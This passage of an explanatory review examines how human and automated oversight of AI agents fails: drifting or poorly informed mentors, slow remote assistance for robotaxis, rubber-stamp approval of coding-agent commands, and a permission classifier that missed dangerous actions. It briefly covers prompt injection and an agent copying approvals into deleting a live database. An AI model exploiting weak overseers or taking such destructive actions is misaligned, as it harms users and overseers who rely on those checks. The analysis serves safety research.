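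The doctors examined different patients, though, which could account for much of the gap between their detection rates. Across the trial's first two phases, doctors found polyps of this size in 56% of examinations of people under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of examinations for inflammatory bowel disease. A doctor who saw many patients with bowel disease would have a low rate whatever their skill. To measure disagreement properly, researchers would need several doctors to examine the same cases.

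The trial also shows how individual doctors' rates changed over time. The doctor with the lowest rate stayed low, at 11.6%, 13.0% and 9.4% in the three phases. Another experienced doctor went from 14.3% to 22.0% and then 27.7%, although the last figure is based on only 47 examinations. The first doctor, at least, seems to have followed a stable rule. If both doctors were on the mentor rota, the agent would receive a mixture of their answers.

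### Mentors whose skills change

A mentor may also change because of the system that is learning from them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that, across 1,443 of these examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

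The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the doctors or periods at random. As the review notes, a seasonal pattern, a different mix of patients or some other trend could have caused the drop.

Pedersen and colleagues tested the same worry prospectively and found no loss of skill. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost none of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination.

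The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31% (confidence interval 11% to 47%). The estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors was a 7% cut in the odds of finding a polyp (confidence interval from a 24% cut to a 12% increase). A true cut in the odds of between 11% and 24% would fit both, if the two measures of detection are comparable. The Norwegian doctors also knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them attentive. A modest loss of skill is therefore plausible but far from established.

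An improvement in the mentor would also break the fixed-mentor assumption. While the AI was switched on, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. An agent that learned from these doctors would learn different behavior depending on whether they were using the AI.

The voting scheme in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm adapts to such changes very slowly because old votes never expire. Suppose a run has a million steps and 100,000 lessons, and halfway through, the doctor switches to a new policy that gives a different answer in 6% of cases. By then, the candidate that matches the new policy has disagreed with the doctor in about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 lessons. To catch up with the candidate that matches the old policy, it needs about 3,000 more lessons in which the two policies differ, and those take the rest of the run.

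If the doctor has become less skilled, the agent protects patients in familiar cases because it keeps copying the doctor's earlier, better judgement. It doesn't protect them in unfamiliar cases, where it asks the doctor and does what the doctor would do now. If the doctor has improved, perhaps after new research on a treatment, the agent keeps following the outdated practice.

The problem could get worse as the agent becomes self-sufficient, which is the result the theorem is meant to guarantee. The agent asks for help less often as it learns, so a mentor with no other work gets less practice. The Polish doctors still performed every examination themselves, and the AI only marked the screen. A mentor who takes over only in rare and difficult cases might lose more skill than those doctors did, though neither study tested such an arrangement.

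### What the doctor sees and the record lacks

Even a perfectly safe and stable mentor can invalidate the proof by knowing more than the agent does. For example, an emergency doctor might see many patients with mild chest pain and normal test results, send most of them home, and admit the few whose skin looks grey and clammy. The agent sees only the patients' records, and nobody records how their skin looks.

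A doctor acting as mentor can be consistent yet appear to contradict herself, because her decisions depend on a state that the agent can't see. For example, she might send one patient home and admit another with an identical record. No policy based on the record can match both decisions, so the mentor's policy isn't in the agent's policy class, however large the designer makes it.

Local generalization also fails. The two records are identical, so the distance between them is zero and the condition allows no difference in safety. But sending one patient home is safe, while sending the other home may be fatal. A larger L doesn't help, because L times zero is still zero.

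Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 patients with this record have the warning sign, and 1 in 10 of those would die if sent home. The answer in 98% of the lessons is "send home", so the agent learns to propose that. The proposal passes the familiarity test because the lessons include an identical record with the same answer. The agent therefore sends everyone home, which adds two deaths per 1,000 patients. It has about a 14% chance of treating 1,000 such patients without a death, while the doctor loses none of them. A stricter threshold makes no difference because the distance is already zero. Extra lessons don't help either, since they only reinforce the majority answer.

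An agent with hidden information can still be safe whenever some action is safe for all the patients it can't tell apart. For example, admitting every patient with this record would waste beds, but nobody would die at home. The ask-for-help algorithm doesn't look for such an action, because it copies what the mentor usually does.

Simulated cases can hide the problem because the doctor, like the system, learns about the patient only from the case file. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft next plans a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent evaluations. The trial may reveal the problem, since a doctor who examines a patient in person may notice things that never reach the system.

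It is less of a problem for the proof when the agent knows more than the mentor. Suppose a software agent has read an entire codebase and an engineer sees only the command it wants to run. The engineer's answer depends on only part of the state, but it is still a fixed function of the whole state, so the proof can apply. The answer may be unsafe, though. An engineer who can't see that a delete command targets the live database may approve it every time, and an agent that copies this mentor faithfully will delete the database.

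### A program as the mentor

Another AI system could avoid several of these problems. If its developers froze its weights and removed randomness from its answers, it would give the same answer every time it saw the same input. It could work from the same record as the agent, and it wouldn't get out of practice. On the Microsoft benchmark, it would also be more accurate than the doctors.

Plaut objects that the supervising system may also behave wrongly in unfamiliar situations, which brings back the original problem. MAI-DxO missed the expected diagnosis in 17% of the complex cases. If the agent and its mentor were built on the same underlying model, they might well miss the same diagnoses, and asking for help would add little.

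## Whether the mentor can be asked in time and pays attention

A mentor's correct answer doesn't help if it arrives too late to prevent harm. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent asks and receives its answer within a single step, and the world doesn't change in between. The mentor also has no queue and never gets tired. Real supervisors need seconds or minutes to answer, often handle queries from many machines at once, and lose concentration.

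### What a delay does to the proof

If the state has changed by the time the operator's answer reaches the delivery robot, local generalization still covers the case. The late answer is no worse than one recorded for another state that is equally far from the current one.

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour moves about 3 metres in a quarter of a second, so a mentor's answer that arrives within that time probably still applies. In five seconds the car moves 67 metres, and it may already have crossed the junction the answer concerns.

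A bigger problem is that the algorithm doesn't specify what the agent should do while it waits, because the model assumes the mentor responds immediately. Plaut recognises that people may respond too slowly and proposes that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing or following a fallback policy.

The guarantee then depends on how safe the fallback is. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 queries about unfamiliar states and waits ten steps for each answer. It spends 100,000 steps waiting, so to keep the total risk from waiting below 0.1, the fallback must add less than one in a million to the risk on each step.

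The random lessons cause less trouble because, during a lesson in a familiar state, the agent carries out its own proposal and needn't wait for the mentor's answer. An operator could work through recordings later, although the learner would make proposals with out-of-date weights until then.

### Where waiting is safe

A safe holding action is one the agent can take without the mentor's help in any state where it might need to ask. Whether one exists depends on the task.

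| Situation | Holding action | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| A software agent is about to run a command | Leave the command unrun | An outage or attack is under way, or the agent is halfway through a change |
| A system is unsure about a non-urgent diagnosis | Wait for a specialist or another test | The disease turns out to be moving fast |
| A car is in traffic | Slow down and pull over | There is nowhere to stop, or the car blocks an ambulance |
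| A drone is hovering | Keep hovering, then land | The battery runs low over a crowd |
| A surgical robot is in the middle of an operation | Hold the instrument still | The patient is bleeding |

Most software tasks and most diagnoses can wait hours, so the delay hardly matters to the proof. For vehicles and operations, the designer needs to know in advance that the holding action is safe, even in states the agent has never encountered. Asking for help was supposed to make such prior knowledge unnecessary.

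### How quickly people respond

A driver behind the wheel is the nearest possible mentor, but even drivers can be slow. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take back control from the automation. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and at that speed a car covers around 800 metres in the longest of those times. The situations weren't urgent and the drivers could choose their moment, so these times overstate how long people need in an emergency.

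Driverless taxis and trucks rely on people in distant offices instead. Seven companies answered questions about this for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Among those that gave figures, a signal typically took 100 to 300 milliseconds to travel one way, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a delay limit for advising a car, which is what most of these workers do.

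Network delay is only a small part of the wait, because a person also has to look at the scene and decide. In its reply to the senator, Waymo wrote that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Its software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers.

Waymo also wrote that these requests aren't designed to help a car avoid collisions in real time. In Santa Monica, for example, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. After the collision, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

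An ask-for-help guarantee could therefore cover, at most, the decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as how to get around an obstacle. When a child runs into the road, the car has to rely on what it has already learned. It can still drive safely. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

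If nobody answers, the usual fallback is to pull over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its safety requirements assume that help may never come, in which case the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. The objection matters most when the vehicle is unsure how to reach the roadside.

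### When many cars ask at once

Remote assistance is economical because one person can help many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Suppose that each car in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once an hour, on average, and needs about one minute of an agent's time. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, so the company needs at least 17 agents. With exactly 17, the agents would be busy 98% of the time, and queues would form whenever a few requests arrived together. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of nearly three minutes. With 20 agents, the average wait falls to about six seconds.

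Now suppose a storm makes 300 cars ask within five minutes. The company would need 60 agents to keep up, but its 20 agents would answer only 100 requests in that time, leaving 200 cars waiting. If the other cars kept asking at their usual rate, the backlog would take about 40 minutes to clear.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and replies took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

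Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so the queue for remote help explains only some of them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also handled most junctions, crossing more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

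Stopped cars sometimes caused harm. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars also got in firefighters' way at two incidents, one of them at the substation where the power cut began. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The surge had overwhelmed the people who could have moved the cars as well as those who answered the cars' requests for help.

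Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. When unsure, the cars asked for help and held still, as a cautious agent should. This is reasonable for one car but can block a street when dozens do it together. Stanford CIS, an internet law research centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Remote staff might have had to free them in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

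The ask-for-help theorem limits how many queries one agent makes over a whole run, but not how many agents ask in the same minute, so it doesn't rule out surges of requests. A familiarity test could even make surges worse, because an event that looks unfamiliar to one car will probably look unfamiliar to every other car that meets it. A shared record could reduce the load, since one answer about a dark junction might serve the whole fleet.

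Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more context. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. At a hearing in March 2026, the company also described a system for handling the most urgent problems first, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

Fewer confirmations shorten the queues but leave some decisions unchecked. Waymo said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was adapting them to its current scale. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often a confirmation used to prevent a mistake. Outsiders can't work that out, because none of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often remote staff step in.

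### A prompt answer that was wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

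The car could hold its position safely, and it did. It might have stayed there if it had received no answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the agent may have been inattentive, had a poor view or misread the question. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so most drivers at the scene did not wait.

The companies had assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and the office cites this incident as a reason for doubt. The incident shows that a wrong answer can get through, but to know how often that happens, we would also need to know how many questions the agents answer correctly. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the federal road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Some of the school bus violations may not have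 involved remote staff.

If the car had been running Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the wrong answer could also have stayed in its record and made "go" look familiar the next time the car approached a bus with its stop arms out.

### How people approve an agent's commands

A coding agent can usually wait as long as necessary for an answer, so the question is how carefully people check its requests. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reported 97%.

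A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they look more closely at plans than at commands. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

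The testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so they might have been more careful at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if engineers protecting their own systems caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

A mentor whose care depends on how many questions came before is also not the fixed mentor that the theorem requires.

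Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar drift over months among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

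The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They lean towards habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also write fewer comments, so the pattern is consistent with both explanations.

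Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. In an Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting works for mistakes a person can spot and undo, but it comes too late once a command has deleted the only copy of something.

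Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a second program, which has been the default for many users since August 2026. The program blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. If the program and the testers had both checked every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the program caught alone.

An earlier version of the program missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work. In most of these cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review changes to high-stakes systems themselves rather than rely on the program. The experiment suggests that this works only if reviewers receive few enough requests to read each one.

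The ask-for-help algorithm would make many requests. With the algorithm's published settings, the delivery robot schedules about 100,000 lessons in a million steps. At ten decisions a second, that is about one lesson a second for 28 hours, mostly about ordinary situations. An operator who answered them all would hardly be alert when an unfamiliar situation came up. The designer could assign the lessons to a separate team working from recordings and keep a rested operator for unfamiliar states, where errors do the most lasting damage.

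### When the person sees the machine's answer first

The theorem assumes that the mentor chooses an action without being influenced by the agent's proposal. In practice, a doctor often sees the AI's suggestion before deciding. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists correctly rated about 80% of images when the suggested rating was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

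The experiment contained far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce, so it measures how people react to errors, not how many patients would be harmed. It also compared different images, some of which may have been harder than others. Still, the drop in accuracy is very large. A doctor who would have been right alone may be wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion, so a hospital that measured the doctor's accuracy without AI would overestimate how much the doctor protects patients from the AI's mistakes. Having the doctor answer before seeing the suggestion would avoid this, but it would use up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

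People also miss problems that the machine fails to flag. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which an automated aid occasionally failed to give a warning. People with the aid missed 41% of the problems, while people without it missed 3%.

The same weakness contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation can cause.

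That driver had a harder job than the theorem's mentor because she had to watch for hours in case something went wrong, whereas the mentor needs to pay attention only when the agent asks. Plaut gives this as a reason to prefer asking for help over constant supervision. This advantage depends on the agent noticing the danger early enough to ask.

### Using AI to direct people's attention

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a favourable case. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, one group had this double reading. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

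Interim results had shown that screening with AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without causing more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include some that the radiologists had missed, were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the lighter workload led to more missed cancers.

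The setting is unusually favourable to a system that asks for help. A mammogram can wait for a reader, and the screening programme can plan its staffing because women come by appointment. At least one radiologist also looked at every examination, even when the AI gave it a low score. In the theorem, by contrast, the agent eventually acts alone in most situations.

The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from directing the second reading to the riskiest cases, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images. Those marks could cause the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found, yet the overall result was better than standard screening. If radiologists did follow some of the system's mistakes, the cancers it helped them find outweighed those errors.

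## Whether the truth lies in a class the agent can learn

Even with a safe mentor who answers every question promptly, the agent has to work out a general rule from the answers. The class of candidate policies must contain the mentor's policy, a condition called realizability, and be simple enough to learn. A larger class is more likely to contain the mentor's policy, but the agent needs more answers to find it.

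### Learning a single cut-off

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug whenever a blood test reads above a certain level. The agent knows the doctor uses a cut-off but not what it is, so each candidate policy prescribes the drug above a different cut-off.

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of states for which the class can match every possible combination of actions. With one patient, a low cut-off means prescribing the drug and a high one means withholding it, so the class covers both possibilities. With two patients, no cut-off would result in treating only the one with the lower reading, so the VC dimension is 1.

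That makes the rule easy to learn if patients arrive at random. After m patients, the agent knows the cut-off lies between the highest reading the doctor left untreated and the lowest she treated. On average, at most about 2/m of all patients fall in that gap, and the agent can be wrong only about them. If the doctor reveals her decision every time, the expected number of mistakes over a million patients is below 30.

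The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing the inputs one at a time. It is infinite for a cut-off on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The adversary starts with a patient at 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it is. The cut-off must then lie in one half of the scale, so the adversary picks a patient in the middle of that half and does the same again, which it can repeat forever because every interval has a midpoint.

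If the machine reports only 1,000 different levels, the adversary eventually runs out of ways to force mistakes. There are 1,001 possible cut-offs, counting the one that treats nobody. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so only one is left after nine mistakes.

Smoothness makes the continuous case learnable by limiting how precisely the adversary can choose the next state. The next state is σ-smooth if no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution, such as the uniform one. Suppose the baseline is uniform and σ is 0.01. After seven halvings, the interval covers 1/128 of the scale, so the adversary can place the next patient inside it with a probability of at most 78%. After 20 halvings, the probability is below 1 in 10,000. Each further mistake takes the adversary about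 twice as long to force as the one before.

### A finite class can still be too large

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every class of policies that a computer can represent is finite. By the halving argument, the Littlestone dimension of such a class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies in it. Even the class of policies that a large neural network can represent therefore counts as learnable, without any smoothness assumption.

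This means very little in practice. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) policies, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 1.6 × 10^10. With two-dimensional states and an L of 1, the limit on added risk is then

T^(−1/6) × 1.6 × 10^10

leaving out constants and logarithms. It falls below 0.1 only after about 10^67 steps. At ten decisions a second, an agent that had been running since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10^18.

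A short clinical protocol is far easier to learn. Suppose the doctor prescribes the drug if one reading is above a cut-off and a second reading is below a different cut-off, and each reading has 1,000 possible levels. There are about a million such protocols, so a learner that sees the doctor's decision after every patient makes at most 19 mistakes, whatever order the patients come in, which is few enough that a doctor who reviews every case could catch them.

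The ask-for-help agent sees far fewer answers, so its limit is much weaker. With each reading rescaled to between 0 and 1, the same formula falls below 0.1 only after about 5 × 10^13 patients if L is 1, or about 50 million if L is 0.1. A small class is necessary but not sufficient for a useful guarantee of this kind.

In practice, networks also learn from far fewer examples than the number of policies would imply, but a proof would need a measure of difficulty that reflects this.

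### Are real states smooth?

Smoothness is most plausible for machines that move. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) notes that noise in a system's dynamics automatically provides a weak form of smoothness, called directional smoothness. Uncertainty about position, which is common in robotics, can have the same effect. But that uncertainty may also hide the robot's true state, which the ask-for-help theorem assumes the agent can see.

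The amount of noise matters as much as its presence. Suppose noise spreads a robot's next state evenly over 1% of the range in each of n dimensions, and the baseline is uniform. Then σ is 0.01^n. With two dimensions, the 1/σ term in the limit on mistakes is 10,000, compared with about 138 for the d log T term when d is 10 and T is a million. With seven dimensions, 1/σ is 10^14, far more than the number of steps. A baseline concentrated on the states the robot usually visits would give a larger σ in routine operation, but it wouldn't help in strange situations because it gives them low probability.

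A clinic seeing new patients is a favourable case. If the patients always come from the baseline population, σ is 1. If an outbreak makes one group of patients ten times as common, σ falls to 0.1. A new disease that was almost absent from the baseline could bring σ close to zero, just when the agent most needs to learn.

Software is the least favourable setting. When an agent runs a deterministic program, all the probability goes to a single next state, and σ can't exceed the baseline probability of that state. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat text generation the same way: the next state is the existing text plus one more token (a word or part of a word).

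No choice of baseline avoids the problem. If there are N states that could each follow with certainty in some situation, at least one of them has a baseline probability of 1/N or less. If the states are texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, N is about 10^470. Users' replies and other people's edits add some randomness, but smoothness has to hold on every step, including steps where the agent only runs its own commands. A software agent would therefore have to rely on a finite Littlestone dimension, and the figure given above for a large network is useless.

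### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Attackers choose some of a software agent's inputs. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. The attacker can search for the exact wording that misleads the agent, but a smoothness assumption rules out such dependence on exact wording.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between random and fully hostile inputs. "Clean" inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an attacker inserts as many others as they like. For each input, the learner predicts yes or no, or abstains. Wrong predictions always count against it, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. The learner never finds out which inputs came from the attacker. The right answer always follows one fixed rule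 from a known class, so the attacker can insert unusual inputs but can't falsify the answers.

If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can work out how much uncertainty each of the two possible answers would leave. When both would leave a lot, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more, so every mistake removes a fixed share of the uncertainty. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs, this learner makes at most 480 mistakes, however the attacker reacts, and on average abstains on at most two clean inputs.

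A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution must trade mistakes against abstentions. If the attacker fixes all the inserted inputs in advance, the best balance in this example is about 3,000 of each, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do substantially better.

An attacker who watches the agent and adapts is harder to defend against, and is more realistic wherever people can test their wording repeatedly. For linear rules with two features and a million inputs, the upper limit on mistakes against such an attacker includes a term of about 16 million. That is more than the number of inputs, so the limit guarantees nothing in this case.

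These results show that finite VC dimension can be enough even when an attacker picks many of the inputs, but they don't yet protect an agent from catastrophe. In the motivating example, a processor guesses which way a program will branch, and a wrong guess only wastes some time. An agent that leaked passwords 480 times would be a disaster, so the method would need something like the familiarity test to limit the harm from each mistake. The feedback also differs. Blanchard and colleagues consider learners that see the right answer every time or only after making a prediction, whereas the ask-for-help agent sees it only when it asks.

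### When no candidate matches the mentor

Few real doctors follow two cut-offs exactly. If the best protocol in the class disagrees with the doctor in 1% of cases, an agent that learns it makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. With a familiarity threshold of 0.01 and an L of 1, the limit on added risk is 100, which is too high to guarantee anything. For a limit of 0.1, the protocol could disagree with the doctor in only 1 of every 100,000 cases.

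In two dimensions, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the horizon T, while the familiarity threshold shrinks only as T^(−1/3). The bound on risk therefore rises as runs get longer, although the theorem is meant to show that it falls.

Research on learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, shows more fully what realizability provides. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, a program fits a policy to recordings of an expert and then acts alone. Its early errors can lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. If the program errs with a small probability on each of H steps, and the first error can spoil all the steps after it, the expected loss grows roughly as H².

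*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) assumes that the expert's policy is in the class and shows that the quadratic growth is often avoidable. The method scores each candidate policy by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's actions. For an expert who follows one fixed rule, the limit on total loss then grows only in proportion to the task's length, H. If the total reward available doesn't depend on H, the limit doesn't grow at all. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss when the researchers kept the total reward available fixed.

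The limit is roughly the logarithm of the number of policies, divided by the number of demonstrations. For the billion-parameter network, it falls below 0.1 after about 10^11 demonstrations, which is still a huge number but far fewer than 10^67.

Without realizability, errors can again grow with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues measured the difference between a model's texts and the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In some problems, the class contains a model with an error of 0.0001, but standard training picks one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the text's length. Ignoring constants, that model's error is 0.1 for 1,000 tokens. A different training method avoids this growth but needs an impractical amount of computation. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no fast algorithm can eliminate the growth for one simple family of models.

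They also list reasons to expect realizability to fail. In robotics, the expert may use information or remember events that the model does not use. A language model may be too small to represent all the text on the internet, or developers may train a weak model to copy a stronger one.

Asking the expert for corrections during training, as the DAgger algorithm does, can help. DAgger's loss grows only in proportion to H if the learner can recover from any single bad action while losing little reward. But according to Foster and colleagues, if one action can forfeit all the later reward, the bound on DAgger's loss is quadratic in H again. The established case for interactive correction is therefore weakest where mistakes are irreversible.

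### Learning to steer from recordings

The results above cover agents that choose from a list of separate actions, such as the next word or a button on a game controller. Errors can grow much faster when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and motor forces do.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a learner that has recordings of an expert but can't collect more or practise on the system. It doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. The expert follows a smooth, deterministic rule, and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, whether the expert is in control or nobody is.

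The researchers constructed problems that meet these conditions but in which small errors still grow exponentially. The learner can copy the expert closely on the recorded states, but when it acts alone for H steps, its error is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error on those states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result applies to learners that produce "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and whose noise, if any, doesn't depend on that state.

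A one-dimensional example from the paper shows how this can happen. The learner has drifted off course by a small amount x. Without correction, the system multiplies the drift by either 1.1 or −1.1 on each step. The learner doesn't know which, and can't find out from the recordings if the expert never drifts. Near zero, any smooth policy adds roughly kx for some number k, so the multiplier becomes 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. Whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of 1.1 or more, and in that case the drift grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The main proof uses a harder version in which doing nothing would be safe, but a learner that did nothing would fail to imitate the expert.

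If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor is at least 2^H for a horizon of H steps, whatever type of policy is used. For 20 steps, that is about a million. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow slowly with the horizon, and 20 steps require about 30 dimensions.

These are worst cases. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its loss didn't grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread out enough around the usual path.

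Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two practical remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is for systems that are stable by themselves. The learner plans several actions at a time and carries them out without reacting to each new state, which keeps small errors from feeding back into its decisions. Many robot arms are stable in this way because a low-level controller steadily pulls the arm towards its target position.

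If the system isn't stable, the researchers add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so the data include the expert's recoveries. In a simulation of a running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The method still requires an expert who can recover from every disturbance. On a public road, even a small deliberate swerve could cause a crash, so designers would have to collect such data on a test track or in a simulator.

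The exponential results don't apply to an agent that can keep asking its mentor, because they assume the expert gives no further help. But they do matter for the proposal to start such an agent with recordings of human driving, which may leave out the recoveries it most needs to learn.

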